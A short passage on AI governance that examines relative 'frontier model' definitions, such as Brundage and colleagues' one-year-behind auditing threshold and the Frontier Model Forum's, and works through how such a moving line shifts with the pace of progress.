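A law that sets a fixed cutoff for computing power or test scores needs regular updating. Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal uses a definition that moves as the best models improve, because it is based on a model being no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum similarly counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least twelve months.

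On Epoch's index, with the best model at 174 and progress of 14 points a year, the line would be at about 160, and a year later it would be at 174. A model that scored 165 would be a frontier model in the first year and an ordinary one in the second, although it had not changed. If it could help someone make a weapon in the first year, it still could in the second, unless defences had improved. Under the percentage method of the 1910s, a person's class could likewise change because other people's scores changed.

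The number of models covered also depends on the pace of progress. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the line would fall to 28 points below the best model and probably cover many more models. If progress nearly stopped, last year's best model would be almost as good as this year's and the line would be close to the top, so very few models would count. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To cover specialised models as well, they suggest using several thresholds, some based on particular dangers, and counting any model that meets at least one.

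They want auditors to focus on the newest models because people understand those least. Older models are still worth checking, since one that is two years behind the best could be dangerous.
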